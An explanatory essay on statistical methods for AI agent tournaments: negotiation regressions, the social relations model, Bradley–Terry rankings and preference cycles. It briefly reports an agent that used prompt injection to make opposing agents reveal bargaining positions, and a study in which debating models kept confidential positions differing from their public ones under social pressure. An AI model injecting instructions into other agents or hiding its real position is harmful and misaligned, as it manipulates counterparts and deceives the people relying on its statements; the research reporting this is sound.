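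The newer version of the paper also includes a preliminary round, in which 254 agents negotiated over a used table. This brings the total to 180,098 negotiations. MIT Sloan (2026) announced the study's publication in PNAS and also gives a total of more than 180,000.

GPT-4.5 rated each prompt from 0 to 100 for warmth, meaning friendliness and empathy, and for dominance, meaning assertiveness. One of the authors rated a fifth of the prompts as a check, and the two sets of ratings agreed well, with intraclass correlations of 0.78 for warmth and 0.76 for dominance. The main regression was:

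agent's outcome = β₀ + β₁ × its warmth + β₂ × its dominance + error

Vaccaro and colleagues used a logistic version to model whether the agents reached a deal. They clustered the standard errors by pair and by the identity of each negotiator. The table shows the estimated effect of one extra point of warmth, with standard errors in brackets.

| Scenario | Outcome | All negotiations | Only those with a deal |
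|---|---|---|---|
| Table | dollars | +0.12 (0.02) | −0.12 (0.04) |
| Chair | dollars | +0.06 (0.02) | −0.02 (0.02) |
| Employment | points | +2.23 (0.47) | −0.66 (0.28) |
| Rental | points | +4.52 (0.55) | −1.79 (0.31) |

Warm agents did better overall because they reached more deals. In the rental scenario, an agent with 50 more points of warmth earned about 226 points more on average, but about 90 fewer in negotiations that ended in a deal. Vaccaro and colleagues conclude that warmth helps agents avoid failed negotiations but doesn't get them better terms. The deal-only figures may be skewed, because warm agents may close difficult deals that cold agents would abandon, and those deals may have worse terms for reasons unrelated to warmth. Participants also chose their own prompts, so warm prompts may differ from cold ones in other ways.

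Dominance had a clearer effect on price. For each extra point of dominance, an agent claimed $0.06 more in the chair scenario, or $0.08 more when only completed deals were counted.

The regression for chair prices has 77,224 rows, one for each side of each negotiation. But warmth and dominance are fixed for each agent, and every agent has exactly 392 rows, so the coefficients are the same as those from a regression on the 197 agents' average outcomes. If an agent's 392 outcomes were independent draws with the regression's standard deviation of about $30.70, chance alone would give the averages a standard deviation of 30.70/√392, or $1.55. Their actual standard deviation is $4.59. Treating the rows as independent would therefore make the standard errors too small by a factor of about three. The factor is 2.2 for points in the employment scenario and 3.7 in the rental scenario.

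If Vaccaro and colleagues entered the agent and its counterpart as separate clusters, their method would leave out the correlation between A's score against B and C's score against A. This would have little effect on the standard errors of the coefficients in the table. Each missing term multiplies A's warmth by an opponent's warmth, both measured from the average. Across a full round robin, the opponents' values almost sum to zero, so the terms nearly cancel. They don't cancel for the overall deal rate or for the sum of an agent's own-trait and partner-trait coefficients, so the standard errors for both could be too small.

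The paper's two versions show how much the calculation of standard errors can matter. In the first version, the effect of dominance on the chair price was 0.051 (standard error 0.040) and was not significant. In the newer version, it is 0.06 (standard error 0.02), with a p-value below 0.001. The number of rows and the estimate barely changed, and both versions describe the same clustering method.

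The spread of the agents' averages supports the newer figure. With 197 agents and a standard deviation of $4.59, the standard error should be about 0.33 divided by the standard deviation of the dominance ratings. A standard error of 0.040 would mean the dominance ratings had a standard deviation of only about 8 points on a 100-point scale, unless warmth and dominance were strongly correlated. Such a small spread seems unlikely, since the published example prompts range from 0 to 100 for dominance.

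Vaccaro and colleagues also tried a model with random effects for agents and pairs, but it failed to converge. They suggest that each pair provided too little data. In the chair negotiations, negative dependence between the two sides' outcomes may also have contributed. A deal divided about $80, and 68 per cent of negotiations ended in one. Together with the standard deviation of $30.70, these figures imply a correlation of about −0.26, and a shared random effect for each pair can't represent a negative correlation.

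The main regression leaves out the counterpart's traits. In a full round robin, this doesn't bias the coefficients for an agent's own traits, which are almost uncorrelated with those of its opponents. When Vaccaro and colleagues added the counterpart's traits as a check, the own-trait coefficients hardly changed. However, the counterpart's warmth affected the agent's earnings more than the agent's own warmth did (6.50 points versus 4.55 in the rental scenario).

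The competition also had to pick a winner from a fixed list of prompts. To decide how many negotiations each agent needed, Vaccaro and colleagues simulated 1,000 competitions by resampling each prompt's results from the preliminary round. They found that 100 to 200 negotiations per agent were typically enough for the same prompt to win at least 95 per cent of the time. Resampling within each prompt was appropriate because the prizes were only for the submitted prompts.

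Some of the paper's best-known findings concern individual agents. "Inject+Voss", one of the best at claiming value, used prompt injection, inserting instructions that made its opponents reveal their bargaining positions. The agent that earned the most points in the contract scenarios reasoned step by step before negotiating and hid that reasoning from its opponents. Hundreds of negotiations support each agent's ranking, but each agent is only one example from which to judge prompt injection or hidden reasoning in general.

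The warmth results have a firmer basis, with 197 prompts in the final round and 254 in the preliminary one. They represent prompts written by people like these participants for GPT-4o mini. Because every agent ran on that model, the standard errors don't measure how the effect of warmth would vary between models.

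## How can a score be split between a system, its partner and their pairing?

An AI agent that cooperates in 75 per cent of its games with one partner may be cooperative with everyone, the partner may bring out cooperation in everyone, or the two may suit each other. A round robin can separate these possibilities because every system meets several partners. The social relations model (SRM), which Kenny and Larry La Voie developed in the late 1970s, does this by splitting each score into an actor effect, a partner effect, a pair effect and noise. In the standard dyadic design, each system has only one partner, so the model can't separate the four parts.

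### The parts of a score

Gill and Swartz (2005), in *Bayesian Analysis of Dyadic Data*, set out the full model. In slightly different symbols, it is:

y_ijk = μ + a_i + b_j + g_ij + e_ijk

Here y_ijk is the score of system i in its k-th encounter with system j, and μ is the overall mean. The actor effect a_i is how far system i's scores lie above or below average across all partners. The partner effect b_j is how far system j raises or lowers its partners' scores. The pair effect g_ij is the adjustment to i's score that is consistent across its encounters with j, and e_ijk is the variation from one encounter to the next.

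Fifteen systems have 15 actor effects, 15 partner effects and 210 pair effects. The SRM treats them as random draws with mean zero, so that an analyst can summarise them by their variances, σ_a², σ_b² and σ_g², alongside the noise variance σ_e². It also allows two kinds of reciprocity:

- Generalised reciprocity is the covariance σ_ab between a system's actor effect and its own partner effect. It is positive if systems that score high also raise others' scores. In a zero-sum contest the correlation is −1 by construction.
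- Dyadic reciprocity is the covariance σ_gg between g_ij and g_ji. It is positive if a system that is unusually cooperative towards one partner gets unusual cooperation back.

Gill and Swartz include a further covariance, σ_ee, between the errors of the two scores from one encounter, as in the standard dyadic design. Together, these quantities determine the covariance between any two scores:

| Two scores | Covariance |
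|---|---|
| A facing B, in two encounters | σ_a² + σ_b² + σ_g² |
| A facing B, and A facing C | σ_a² |
| A facing C, and B facing C | σ_b² |
| A facing B, and C facing A | σ_ab |
| A facing B, and B facing A, in one encounter | 2σ_ab + σ_gg + σ_ee |
| A facing B, and C facing D | 0 |

The dyadic-robust estimator allows for all of these covariances without separating them. Two-way clustering by scoring system and by partner omits the covariances in the two rows that contain σ_ab.

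If N systems meet in a full round robin, the system effects contribute (σ_a² + σ_b² + 2σ_ab)/N to the variance of the average score. The simpler model for undirected scores is the special case where each system's actor and partner effects are identical. *Multilevel modelling of double-sampled clustered social networks with individual-level data* (2026) makes the same point about help between people, noting that if generalised reciprocity is 1, the actor and partner effects can be replaced by one effect per person for taking part in exchanges in either direction.

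### A worked round robin

Suppose four systems play a cooperation game. Each cell gives the percentage of games in which the row system cooperated with the column system.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Row mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | – | 75 | 65 | 60 | 66.7 |
| **2** | 75 | – | 60 | 45 | 60.0 |
| **3** | 45 | 40 | – | 35 | 40.0 |
| **4** | 40 | 25 | 35 | – | 33.3 |
| **Column mean** | 53.3 | 46.7 | 53.3 | 46.7 | 50.0 |

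System 1's row mean is 16.7 points above the grand mean, but this understates its actor effect. System 1 brings out more cooperation than any other system, and it is the only one that never meets system 1. The round-robin estimator corrects for this. Hayashi, Kimura and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Role of Big Five Personality Traits in Audio-Visual Rapport Estimation*, print it in this form for n members:

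a_i = [(n−1)²/(n(n−2))] × row mean + [(n−1)/(n(n−2))] × column mean − [(n−1)/(n−2)] × grand mean

The formula follows from the fact that estimated partner effects sum to zero over all n systems. Those of system i's n − 1 partners must then sum to −b_i. If pair effects cancel out within each row and column, this gives:

row mean − grand mean = a_i − b_i/(n−1)

column mean − grand mean = b_i − a_i/(n−1)

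Solving the two equations for a_i gives its estimator, and swapping the row and column means in it gives the estimator for b_i. With four systems, the three multipliers are 1.125, 0.375 and 1.5. System 1's actor effect is therefore 75 + 20 − 75, or 20.

| System | Row mean minus grand mean | Actor effect | Partner effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +16.7 | +20 | +10 |
| 2 | +10.0 | +10 | 0 |
| 3 | −10.0 | −10 | 0 |
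| 4 | −16.7 | −20 | −10 |

Subtraction then gives the pair effects. System 1 cooperates with system 2 in 75 per cent of games, so the pair effect is 75 − 50 − 20 − 0 = +5. System 2 also cooperates with system 1 in 75 per cent of games, but here the 25 points above 50 consist of 10 from system 2's own tendency to cooperate, 10 from system 1's influence and 5 from the pairing. The pair effects are +5 in both directions for 1–2 and 3–4, −5 for 1–3 and 2–4, and zero for 1–4 and 2–3.

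The correction shrinks as the number of systems grows, but it can still matter when partner effects are much larger than actor effects. *Receiver Decides Agent-to-Agent Negotiations* (Sadab, Hasnain and colleagues, 2026) reports a round robin of 15 agents in which a requester tries to get money from a holder that has $100. The score is the share of the money transferred, so the requester is the actor and the holder is the partner. One agent, a version of Qwen3-8B that the team had fine-tuned on persuasive dialogues, gave away 83.5 per cent of its money as a holder, far more than any other. As a requester it obtained 19.8 per cent, slightly below the tournament average of 20.9. But the other 14 requesters all faced this very generous holder, while the agent did not play against itself. Correcting for this by applying the round-robin formula to the published averages puts it about 3 points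 above average as a requester.

### Separating pair effects from noise

With one encounter per pairing, an analyst can't separate the pair effect g_ij from the noise e_ijk. If each cooperation rate in the worked table came from 20 games, its standard error would be about 11 points, and the pair effects of 5 points could easily be due to chance. With 400 games, the standard error would be 2.4 points. The matching signs in the two directions wouldn't rule out chance, since a few unusually cooperative games between systems 1 and 2 would raise both systems' rates.

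Replicates separate the pair effect from noise because the pair effect persists from one encounter to the next and noise does not. Kenny, in *Mathematics of the SRM*, recommends measuring the same thing either twice or in two different ways. With people, however, the relationship may have changed by the second measurement. Gill and Swartz reanalysed a study in which new residents of a university dormitory rated their attraction to one another in weeks 1, 2, 4, 6 and 8. The largest changes came early, especially between the first two ratings. Their model let every effect vary from week to week, so each week had only one rating per directed pair and the pair effect also served as the error term. With AI systems that keep no memory between encounters, an evaluator can repeat the first encounter as often as they want.

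Sadab and colleagues had either four or six games for each directed pairing. When they fitted only requester and holder effects, 51 per cent of the variance was left over. Using the repeated games, they attributed 3 per cent of the total variance to pair effects and 48 per cent to noise. Pair effects therefore seem to have been small overall in this tournament, though the 3 per cent estimate has no confidence interval. With five games per pairing, the noise in a pairing's average would still be about 10 per cent of the total variance, three times the estimated pair variance, which is too much to reliably identify which pairings were unusual.

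### Estimating variances and reciprocity

Estimated actor effects vary more than the true ones, because each estimate also picks up pair effects and noise from a limited number of partners. Kenny illustrates this with a round robin of six people, where the estimated actor effects have a variance of 1.772. Reanalysing the same data in groups of five raises the variance to 1.894, and groups of four raise it to 2.112. Correcting for the number of partners gives an estimate of 1.306 for all three group sizes.

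For n systems, the correction subtracts [(n−1)σ_g² + σ_gg]/(n(n−2)), where both terms include any noise that the analyst can't separate. In the worked table, each pair effect is the same in both directions, so σ_g² and σ_gg are equal. The squares of the six pair effects sum to 100. Only two of the six are free to vary, because each system's pair effects must sum to zero, so σ_g² and σ_gg are both 100/2 = 50. The correction is then 25, which reduces the actor variance from 333 to 308 and the partner variance from 67 to 42.

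Covariances need a similar correction, [σ_g² + (n−1)σ_gg]/(n(n−2)), which is also 25 here and reduces σ_ab from 133 to 108. The generalised reciprocity correlation is 108/√(308 × 42), or about 0.96, so the systems that cooperate most also get the most cooperation from others. If the four systems were a random sample from a population, the standard error of the average cooperation rate would be about 12 points. Treating the 12 rates as independent would give 4.8 points.

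An analyst who correlated the row means with the column means would get 0.24 instead of 0.96. This method always biases the correlation downwards, because a system that raises others' scores is never paired with itself, so its row mean is too low. The bias is roughly (σ_a/σ_b + σ_b/σ_a)/(n−1), so it can be large even with many systems if the two kinds of effect have very different spreads.

In the tournament, Sadab and colleagues found a correlation of 0.17 between the average amount an agent extracted and the average amount it retained, which means −0.17 between the amounts it extracted and gave away. Applying the round-robin formula to the published averages changes the −0.17 to about +0.15. With 15 agents, the 95 per cent interval would run from about −0.4 to 0.6, so the sign is unknown. This fits the paper's broader conclusion that an agent's skill at asking for money is a poor predictor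 of how well it keeps money. Kenny suggests computing such correlations only if actor and partner effects each explain at least 10 per cent of the variance. In the tournament, the requester's identity explained only about 2 per cent.

The same bias may exaggerate a negative correlation in *Agents-as-Peers* (2026), where 12 agents graded each other's answers. Agents that gave generous grades tended to receive low ones (r = −0.685). If generosity and quality vary equally across the agents, correcting for the missing self-grades would weaken the correlation to about −0.58, which is still strong.

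Dyadic reciprocity is harder to measure because noise lowers the observed correlation. In the tournament, A's request to B and B's request to A occur in separate games with unrelated errors. With about five games in each direction, even perfect dyadic reciprocity would produce a correlation of only about 0.24 between the observed pair effects. *Multilevel modelling of double-sampled clustered social networks with individual-level data* reports a similar pattern in people, with substantially lower estimates of both kinds of reciprocity between individuals when the analysis used only one report of each exchange, as expected if reports contain errors.

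### Adding traits to the model

The SRM measures the size of the effects, and the traits in an APIM can help explain them. If x_i is a trait of system i, and m_ij is a feature of the pairing, such as whether both systems come from the same developer, an analyst can write:

a_i = α × x_i + u_i

b_j = β × x_j + v_j

g_ij = δ × m_ij + w_ij

Each trait is a deviation from its average. α is the own-trait coefficient, and β is the partner-trait coefficient. The remainders u, v and w have the same variance-covariance structure as the original effects.

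Suppose systems 1 and 2 in the worked table have prompts that tell them to be friendly, and systems 3 and 4 don't. The friendly systems cooperate 30 points more than the others (α = 30), and their partners cooperate 10 points more than the others' partners (β = 10). Two systems with the same kind of prompt cooperate a further 7.5 points (δ = 7.5). Friendliness accounts for 90 per cent of the sum of squared actor effects and half of the sum of squared partner effects.

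The remainders u_i are +5, −5, +5 and −5, so two systems with the same prompt still differ by 10 points. An APIM that only links the two errors within each encounter would treat this lasting difference as new noise in every game. With enough games, its estimate of the effect of friendliness would look very precise, even though it is based on only two friendly systems and two others. In Vaccaro and colleagues' regression for the MIT competition, the part of an agent's actor effect that warmth and dominance don't explain also stays in the error.

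Once traits are added to the model, the reciprocity correlations describe only what the traits leave unexplained. *Multilevel modelling of double-sampled clustered social networks with individual-level data* warns that these correlations can change in size and even in sign. For example, if friendly agents both give and receive more cooperation, adding friendliness to the model could remove most of the generalised reciprocity.

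### Self-play and the missing diagonal

The diagonal of the table is usually empty in human data, but self-play can fill it for AI systems. The SRM predicts a self-play score of μ + a_i + b_i, since the system is both actor and partner. For the worked table, these predictions are 80, 60, 40 and 20.

The round-robin estimator gives the same result as filling the empty cells with these predictions and taking ordinary averages. With 80 in the empty cell, system 1's row mean becomes 70, 20 points above the grand mean of 50.

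Real self-play scores may differ from the predictions. If two copies of system 1 cooperated in 95 per cent of their games, the 15 points above the prediction would be a self-pairing effect, which might arise because the copies share conventions that other systems don't. Putting 95 in the table and taking ordinary averages would raise system 1's actor effect from 20 to 22.8, making it look more cooperative towards everyone. It is better to estimate the actor and partner effects from encounters between different systems, then compare the self-play scores with the predictions.

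*Composition, Not Conversation* (2026) makes this kind of comparison for grading. Eleven models graded every conversation, including their own. All eleven gave themselves higher grades than expected from their average leniency as judges and the average score they received, by 2.6 points on average. This understates the difference because both averages include the self-grades. Compared with the grades the models gave each other, the self-grades were about 2.9 points higher.

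Self-play can't replace encounters between different systems, because each self-play score contains only the sum of the system's actor, partner and self-pairing effects. A system with an actor effect of +20 and a partner effect of −20 would look average. *What LLM Agents Say When No One Is Watching*, a July 2026 study, covers ten models and 750 debates, each between two copies of the same model. Its data fill only the diagonal of a ten-by-ten table and can't be used to estimate the SRM, which the study cites only as background.

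The debaters had roles in a workplace, political or academic setting, and each gave a public position and a confidential one that its opponent never saw. Some prompts gave one debater a social reason to agree with the other, such as a sponsor's influence over its career. That debater's public and confidential positions differed 39.9 per cent of the time, compared with 2.8 per cent without such a reason. When the reason came from past events, the rate ranged from 9.3 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6 to 92 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

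The comparison with the unpressured debates is valid because the models are the same in both conditions. But the difference between Claude and Gemini could arise because Gemini is more willing to hide its disagreement, or because a copy of Gemini is harder to disagree with in public. Pairing Gemini under pressure with Claude as its opponent, and the reverse, would help separate these explanations. A full set of such pairings would add 90 directed combinations to the ten in the study.

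### Three ways to fit the model

The moment method used for the worked table sets observed sums of squares equal to their expected values and solves for the variances. It needs no iterative search and works well for a complete round robin. But it can produce negative variance estimates, which analysts usually set to zero, and correlations below −1 or above 1.

Likelihood methods estimate the variances and covariances that make the observed scores most probable. The multilevel version handles missing pairings and unequal numbers of encounters, but Gill and Swartz note that its inferences rely on large-sample approximations. Sadab and colleagues fitted their full data by likelihood and by moments and got almost the same answer, with holders accounting for 47.2 per cent of the variance by likelihood and 46.7 per cent by moments. On smaller subsets the likelihood model did not converge, so they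 used moments. Vaccaro and colleagues could also have used moments when their random-effects model failed to converge.

Bayesian methods combine the data with prior distributions for the variances and correlations. They keep every variance positive and every correlation between −1 and 1, and they don't depend on large-sample approximations. But with only a few systems, the prior can strongly influence the result. For the dormitory ratings, Gill and Swartz reasoned that an average of 78.1 on a 100-point scale leaves at most 21.9 points for a large positive effect. They treated this as three standard deviations, which gives a prior variance of about 50, and they recommend checking whether other prior variances change the conclusions. *Methods and Software for the Multilevel Social Relations Model* (Koster, Leckie and colleagues, 2019) provides a Bayesian tutorial that covers yes-or-no outcomes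 and counts as well as continuous scores. An evaluator could use the yes-or-no version to model whether two agents reach a deal, and the count version to model how many concessions each one makes.

### Use in AI research

AI researchers have used parts of the SRM more often than the whole model. Hayashi and colleagues applied the SRM to eight groups of four friends, who rated their rapport after online conversations. They split both the human ratings and a machine-learning model's predictions of those ratings into actor, partner and pair effects to see which effects the predictions captured. No AI systems interacted with each other in that study.

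*Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations* (2026) comes closer. It simulates online discussions between agents that run on different language models. When two models shared a simulation, an agent's own model explained 10 per cent of the variance in comments per post, and the agent's and partner's models together explained 28 per cent. The analysis regresses this outcome on the identities of actor and partner, without the SRM's random effects or reciprocity.

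Sadab and colleagues do name the SRM and estimate its actor, partner and pair variances for AI agents that interact directly. Their confidence intervals treat the 15 agents as a fixed set, so their percentages describe those agents and not language models in general. They report only the correlation between raw averages for generalised reciprocity, not an SRM estimate, and they don't estimate dyadic reciprocity. Both could be estimated from their data, since every pair of agents played in both roles, but the estimate of dyadic reciprocity would be very imprecise because each pairing played so few games.

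## What remains of the model when one system's win is the other's loss?

If a win counts as +1 and a loss as −1, A's score against B is always the negative of B's score against A. The social relations model then reduces to the difference between the two systems' strengths plus a pair effect.

### How the actor and partner effects merge

Suppose y_ij = −y_ji for every pair. Each score cancels its mirror image, so the overall mean μ is zero. Each system's column in the table contains the same numbers as its row with the signs reversed, so its partner effect is minus its actor effect (b_j = −a_j). A strong chess player scores well and lowers its opponents' scores by the same amount. The model becomes:

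y_ij = a_i − a_j + g_ij

Swapping i and j reverses the sign of y_ij and of a_i − a_j, so it must also reverse the sign of the pair effect (g_ji = −g_ij). If A does better than expected against B, then B does worse than expected by the same amount.

The round-robin estimator also becomes simpler. The column mean is minus the row mean and the grand mean is zero, so for n systems:

a_i = [(n−1)² − (n−1)] / [n(n−2)] × row mean = (n−1)/n × row mean = row sum / n

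*Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory* (Jiang, Lim and colleagues, 2008) derives the same formula by least squares, choosing the strengths whose differences come closest to the observed scores. If every pair has met and all pairs have equal weight, the solution is again the row sum divided by n, which voting theorists call the Borda count.

Subtracting these differences leaves the pair effects, which sum to zero across each system's opponents. They therefore favour no system overall and consist entirely of loops, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. Splitting the scores into a ranking part and a cyclic part is called the Hodge decomposition. Twenty systems have 190 pairwise scores, which split into 19 independent numbers for the ranking part and 171 for the cyclic part.

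If some pairs never met, the cyclic part can include loops that can't be found by checking triangles. For example, A may beat B, B beat C, C beat D and D beat A, with no matches between A and C or between B and D.

### Why sharing a system can be harmless

For wins and losses, the natural scale is the log-odds, log(p/(1−p)), where p is the probability that i beats j. Swapping i and j changes p to 1−p and flips the sign of the log-odds, so log-odds always have the zero-sum form. If all pair effects are zero, the log-odds equal a_i − a_j, which is the Bradley–Terry model that Arena uses.

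A difference of 1 in strength, measured in log-odds, means a win rate of 73 per cent. If A is stronger than B by 1 and B is stronger than C by 1, then A is stronger than C by 2, and the model implies that A beats C 88 per cent of the time, even if A and C never meet. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) points out that Arena relies on this kind of transitivity to rank systems without matching every pair.

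Two votes that share a system can be independent if the model is correct and the list of systems is fixed, because each system's strength is then a constant to estimate rather than part of the error. Okahara, Nakagawa and Sugasawa (2026), in *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley–Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory*, state the usual assumption that, given the win probabilities, each pair's results are independent of every other pair's.

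Suppose A beats B 73 per cent of the time and C 88 per cent of the time. If A wins a vote against B, its chance in the next vote against C is still 88 per cent. Sharing A therefore does not by itself make the votes dependent, so the analyst needs no dyadic correction for it. The estimated strengths of A and B are correlated because they depend on some of the same votes, but the usual likelihood formulas allow for this. Votes can still be dependent for other reasons, such as a shared voter or prompt, which matters for the intervals that arenas report.

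### What a single ranking leaves out

Xing (2026) proves in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* that Bradley–Terry strengths can reproduce a set of log-odds exactly only if the log-odds sum to zero around every loop. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with log-odds of 1. The sum around this loop is 3. Each system's log-odds against the other two are 1 and −1, which sum to zero, so the fitted strengths are equal.

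| Pairing | True win rate | Fitted using all pairs | Fitted without C–A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 73% | 50% | 73% |
| B against C | 73% | 50% | 73% |
| C against A | 73% | 50% | 12% |

If the evaluator drops the C–A matches, the fitted strengths of A, B and C become +1, 0 and −1, and A ranks first. Dropping A–B would put B first, and dropping B–C would put C first. The model fits the two remaining pairings perfectly, so nothing in the data shows the error. Singh and Davidov (2026), in *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data*, prove that their tests can't detect misfit when the compared pairs form a tree (a connected network with no loops). A benchmark that compares every system with one fixed baseline has this structure.

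Uneven sampling has a similar effect. With 1,000 votes each for A–B and B–C but only 100 for C–A, the Bradley–Terry strengths of A, B and C are about 0.74, 0 and −0.74. The model predicts that A beats C 81 per cent of the time, but the true figure is 27 per cent.

More votes don't correct this, because the pair effect is present in every vote between the same two systems. Increasing the votes for each of the three pairs from 100 to 10,000 reduces the model's standard error for A's predicted win rate against B from about 4 percentage points to 0.4, but the prediction is still about 50 per cent instead of 73.

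Testing a system against more opponents does help when estimating its average strength against a long list of them. If pair effects have a standard deviation of 0.2 and a system meets ten randomly chosen opponents, the choice of opponents alone gives its estimated strength a standard deviation of about 0.06, however many votes each pairing gets.

Pair effects can also distort a ranking when the winners don't form a cycle. In an example adapted from Xing, A beats both B and C 60 per cent of the time, while B beats C 88 per cent of the time. Bradley–Terry still ranks B first, because B's large advantage over C outweighs its narrow loss to A. Singh and Davidov (2024), in *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data*, therefore separate cyclicality, where the scores have a cyclic part, from intransitivity, where the winners can't be put in order. Every intransitive set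 of results has a cyclic part, but transitive results can have one too.

### Ties, "both bad" votes and position

Counting a tie as half a win for each side preserves the zero-sum form but reduces the apparent margin. *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* (2026) defines the margin as wins minus losses, divided by all comparisons including ties. If A wins 30 votes, B wins 10 and 60 are ties, A's margin is 0.2, compared with 0.5 if the ties are excluded.

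Davidson's model instead treats a tie as a third outcome. If d is the difference in strength, the probabilities of a win for i, a win for j and a tie are proportional to e^(d/2), e^(−d/2) and ν. The tie parameter ν can differ between pairs, and swapping i and j leaves it unchanged, so it behaves like an undirected score. If some systems tie more often against all opponents, a model that uses one ν for all pairs leaves that tendency in the errors, and votes that share a system become correlated again.

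A vote that both answers are bad reflects the quality of the two answers together, which a difference in strengths can't represent. If an analyst counts it as an ordinary tie, two poor systems get the same result as two excellent ones.

An advantage for the answer shown first breaks the zero-sum form in another way. If i appears first, the model is:

log-odds that i wins = h + a_i − a_j + g_ij

The position advantage h doesn't change sign when the systems swap places, so evaluators can separate it from the other terms by running both orders. Half the sum of the log-odds that i wins when i is first and the log-odds that j wins when j is first is h, and half their difference is a_i − a_j + g_ij.

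Position can also create a false cycle. Suppose systems A, B and C are equally good, but A is always shown before B, B before C and C before A. If h is 0.2, the system shown first wins 55 per cent of the time, so A appears to beat B, B to beat C and C to beat A. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reports that, when language models act as judges, non-transitivity correlates strongly with the effect of changing the answers' positions.

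### Are there real cycles among AI systems?

Small samples produce cycles by chance. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 55 per cent of the time, the three log-odds sum to 0.6. With 100 votes per pair, the standard error of this sum is 0.35, so the cycle could easily be noise. With 1,000 votes per pair, it is 0.11, and the sum is more than five standard errors from zero. But 20 systems contain 1,140 groups of three, and about 57 of these would pass a 5 per cent test even if there were no real cycles. The test by Singh and Davidov avoids this problem by adding up the squared gaps between observed and fitted scores across all pairs, then comparing the total with the one expected from noise alone.

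Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Who is a Better Player*, ran round robins of 20 language models in five board games. Each pair met three times per game, for 2,850 matches in all, and the researchers drew an arrow from the best-of-three winner to the loser. The arrows formed 93 loops in Gomoku (five in a row), 79 each in Reversi and tic-tac-toe, and 93 in a game whose rules the players negotiated. Chess had only eight, but most chess games were draws, and a drawn pairing has no arrow.

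Zhou and colleagues interpret the loops partly as evidence that models have different strengths against different opponents. However, they don't compare the counts with chance, which could produce many loops when each pair plays only three games. Suppose A beats B and B beats C 60 per cent of the time, and A beats C 69 per cent of the time. These win rates fit Bradley–Terry, but best-of-three results would still form a loop about 19 per cent of the time.

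Counting circles of three can't settle the question. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, use a classical formula for a round robin with one result per pair and no draws:

number of circular triples = number of triples − Σ s_i(s_i − 1)/2

Here s_i is the number of opponents that system i beats. The formula works because every non-circular triple has exactly one system that beats the other two. The number of circular triples therefore depends only on each system's total wins. Bradley–Terry strengths depend on the same totals, so this number can't show whether the model has missed any pair effects.

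Repeated games give better evidence of whether cycles are real. *Game Arena* (2026) evaluated eight models in Werewolf, a game of hidden roles, and found no cycles in the full data. Random samples of 1,000 games contained 2.048 cycles on average, compared with 0.047 in samples the size of the full data set, so most cycles in the smaller samples were noise.

In an early set of votes from Chatbot Arena (now Arena), *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (2026) found that GPT-4 beat every other selected model, but that some weaker models formed cycles. These cycles appear in observed win rates, so some may be due to chance. Xing tested for this and found a cyclic component larger than sampling noise would produce.

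Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (*Similar Models, Broken Odds*, 2026) identify one source of pair effects in 1.8 million Arena votes on 129 models. When two models are related, the stronger one wins more often than Bradley–Terry predicts. Llama 3 70B beat Llama 3 8B in 64.7 per cent of the 7,797 decisive votes between them, but their results against other models implied 60.3 per cent. The standard error of the observed rate is about 0.5 percentage points. Bakshi and colleagues suggest that voters compare near-copies on the few details that differ.

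Their model multiplies the difference in strength by a factor k for each kind of pair:

log-odds that i wins = k_ij × (a_i − a_j)

Relative to unrelated models, k was 1.37 for versions of the same model, 1.26 for different sizes in one generation and 1.12 for other models from the same developer. A factor of 1.37 raises a predicted win rate of 70 per cent to 76 per cent. A smaller set of votes from 2025 gave 1.24, 1.15 and 1.17 respectively.

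These estimates exclude ties, which are also more common between related models. Versions of the same model tie 44 per cent of the time, and unrelated models 35 per cent. With Davidson's model, which allows for ties, the factor for versions is 1.21 if "both bad" votes count as ties and 1.43 if they are excluded. The size of that effect is therefore uncertain, but the other two factors barely change.

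A positive k can exaggerate an advantage but can't reverse it, so this kind of pair effect never produces a cycle of winners. Correcting for it barely changed the order of the leaderboard. Bakshi and colleagues also found that more flexible models, which allow cycles, predicted new votes almost no better. Large cycles therefore seem to be rare on Arena.

Smaller pair effects may be common. The 2024 results varied 1.71 times as much as independent votes would. With an average of about 430 decisive votes per pair, pair effects with a standard deviation of about 0.09, or 2 percentage points in an even match, would explain the extra variation. Changes over time or repeated votes by the same people could also explain some of it. A 2-point effect is hard to detect with 100 votes, where the standard error is 5 points, but it is four times the standard error with 10,000 votes.

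### Cycles within one judge's choices

A real cycle in a board game comes from how the players match up, because the rules determine the winner. When people vote on the winner, a cycle can also come from disagreement among the voters. Suppose one third of voters rank three chatbots A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B. Each voter is consistent, but A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by two to one.

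Combining consistent rankings can't produce a circle whose three win rates average more than 67 per cent, because each ranking can agree with at most two of the circle's three preferences. The circle with 73 per cent win rates must therefore involve something else, such as match-up advantages in a game or a judge who uses different criteria for different pairs.

*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) looks for inconsistencies within single language models. Seven models each completed four tasks, covering jokes, moral dilemmas, city populations and isotope half-lives. In each task, they compared every pair of 50 items repeatedly, in both orders and with four versions of the prompt.

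The study tested strong stochastic transitivity, which requires that a model that usually prefers A to B and B to C also prefer A to C at least as often as it prefers A to B or B to C, whichever is more frequent. To allow for noise, Chawla and colleagues simulated choices that depended only on the difference between the items' average win rates. Violations exceeded the simulated level in nearly all cases, and also when the analysis kept the prompt and order fixed. The average shortfall exceeded the simulated level by about 9 percentage points for OLMo 3 7B on the moral dilemmas, but by only 0.02 points for Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations.

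Such violations don't always involve a circle, since sharper choices between similar items, as on Arena, could also cause them. But there were some circles. In a dilemma about whom a runaway car should hit, GPT-OSS 20B chose to hit a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favoured hitting the old woman rather than the athlete.

Chawla and colleagues propose that a single AI model can act like a group of voters, switching between several consistent rankings. A mixture of Bradley–Terry models often predicted unseen pairs better than a single one, especially for the moral dilemmas and half-lives. This supports their explanation, but they have no independent evidence that the AI models contain separate rankings, and they note that correlated noise could produce similar results.

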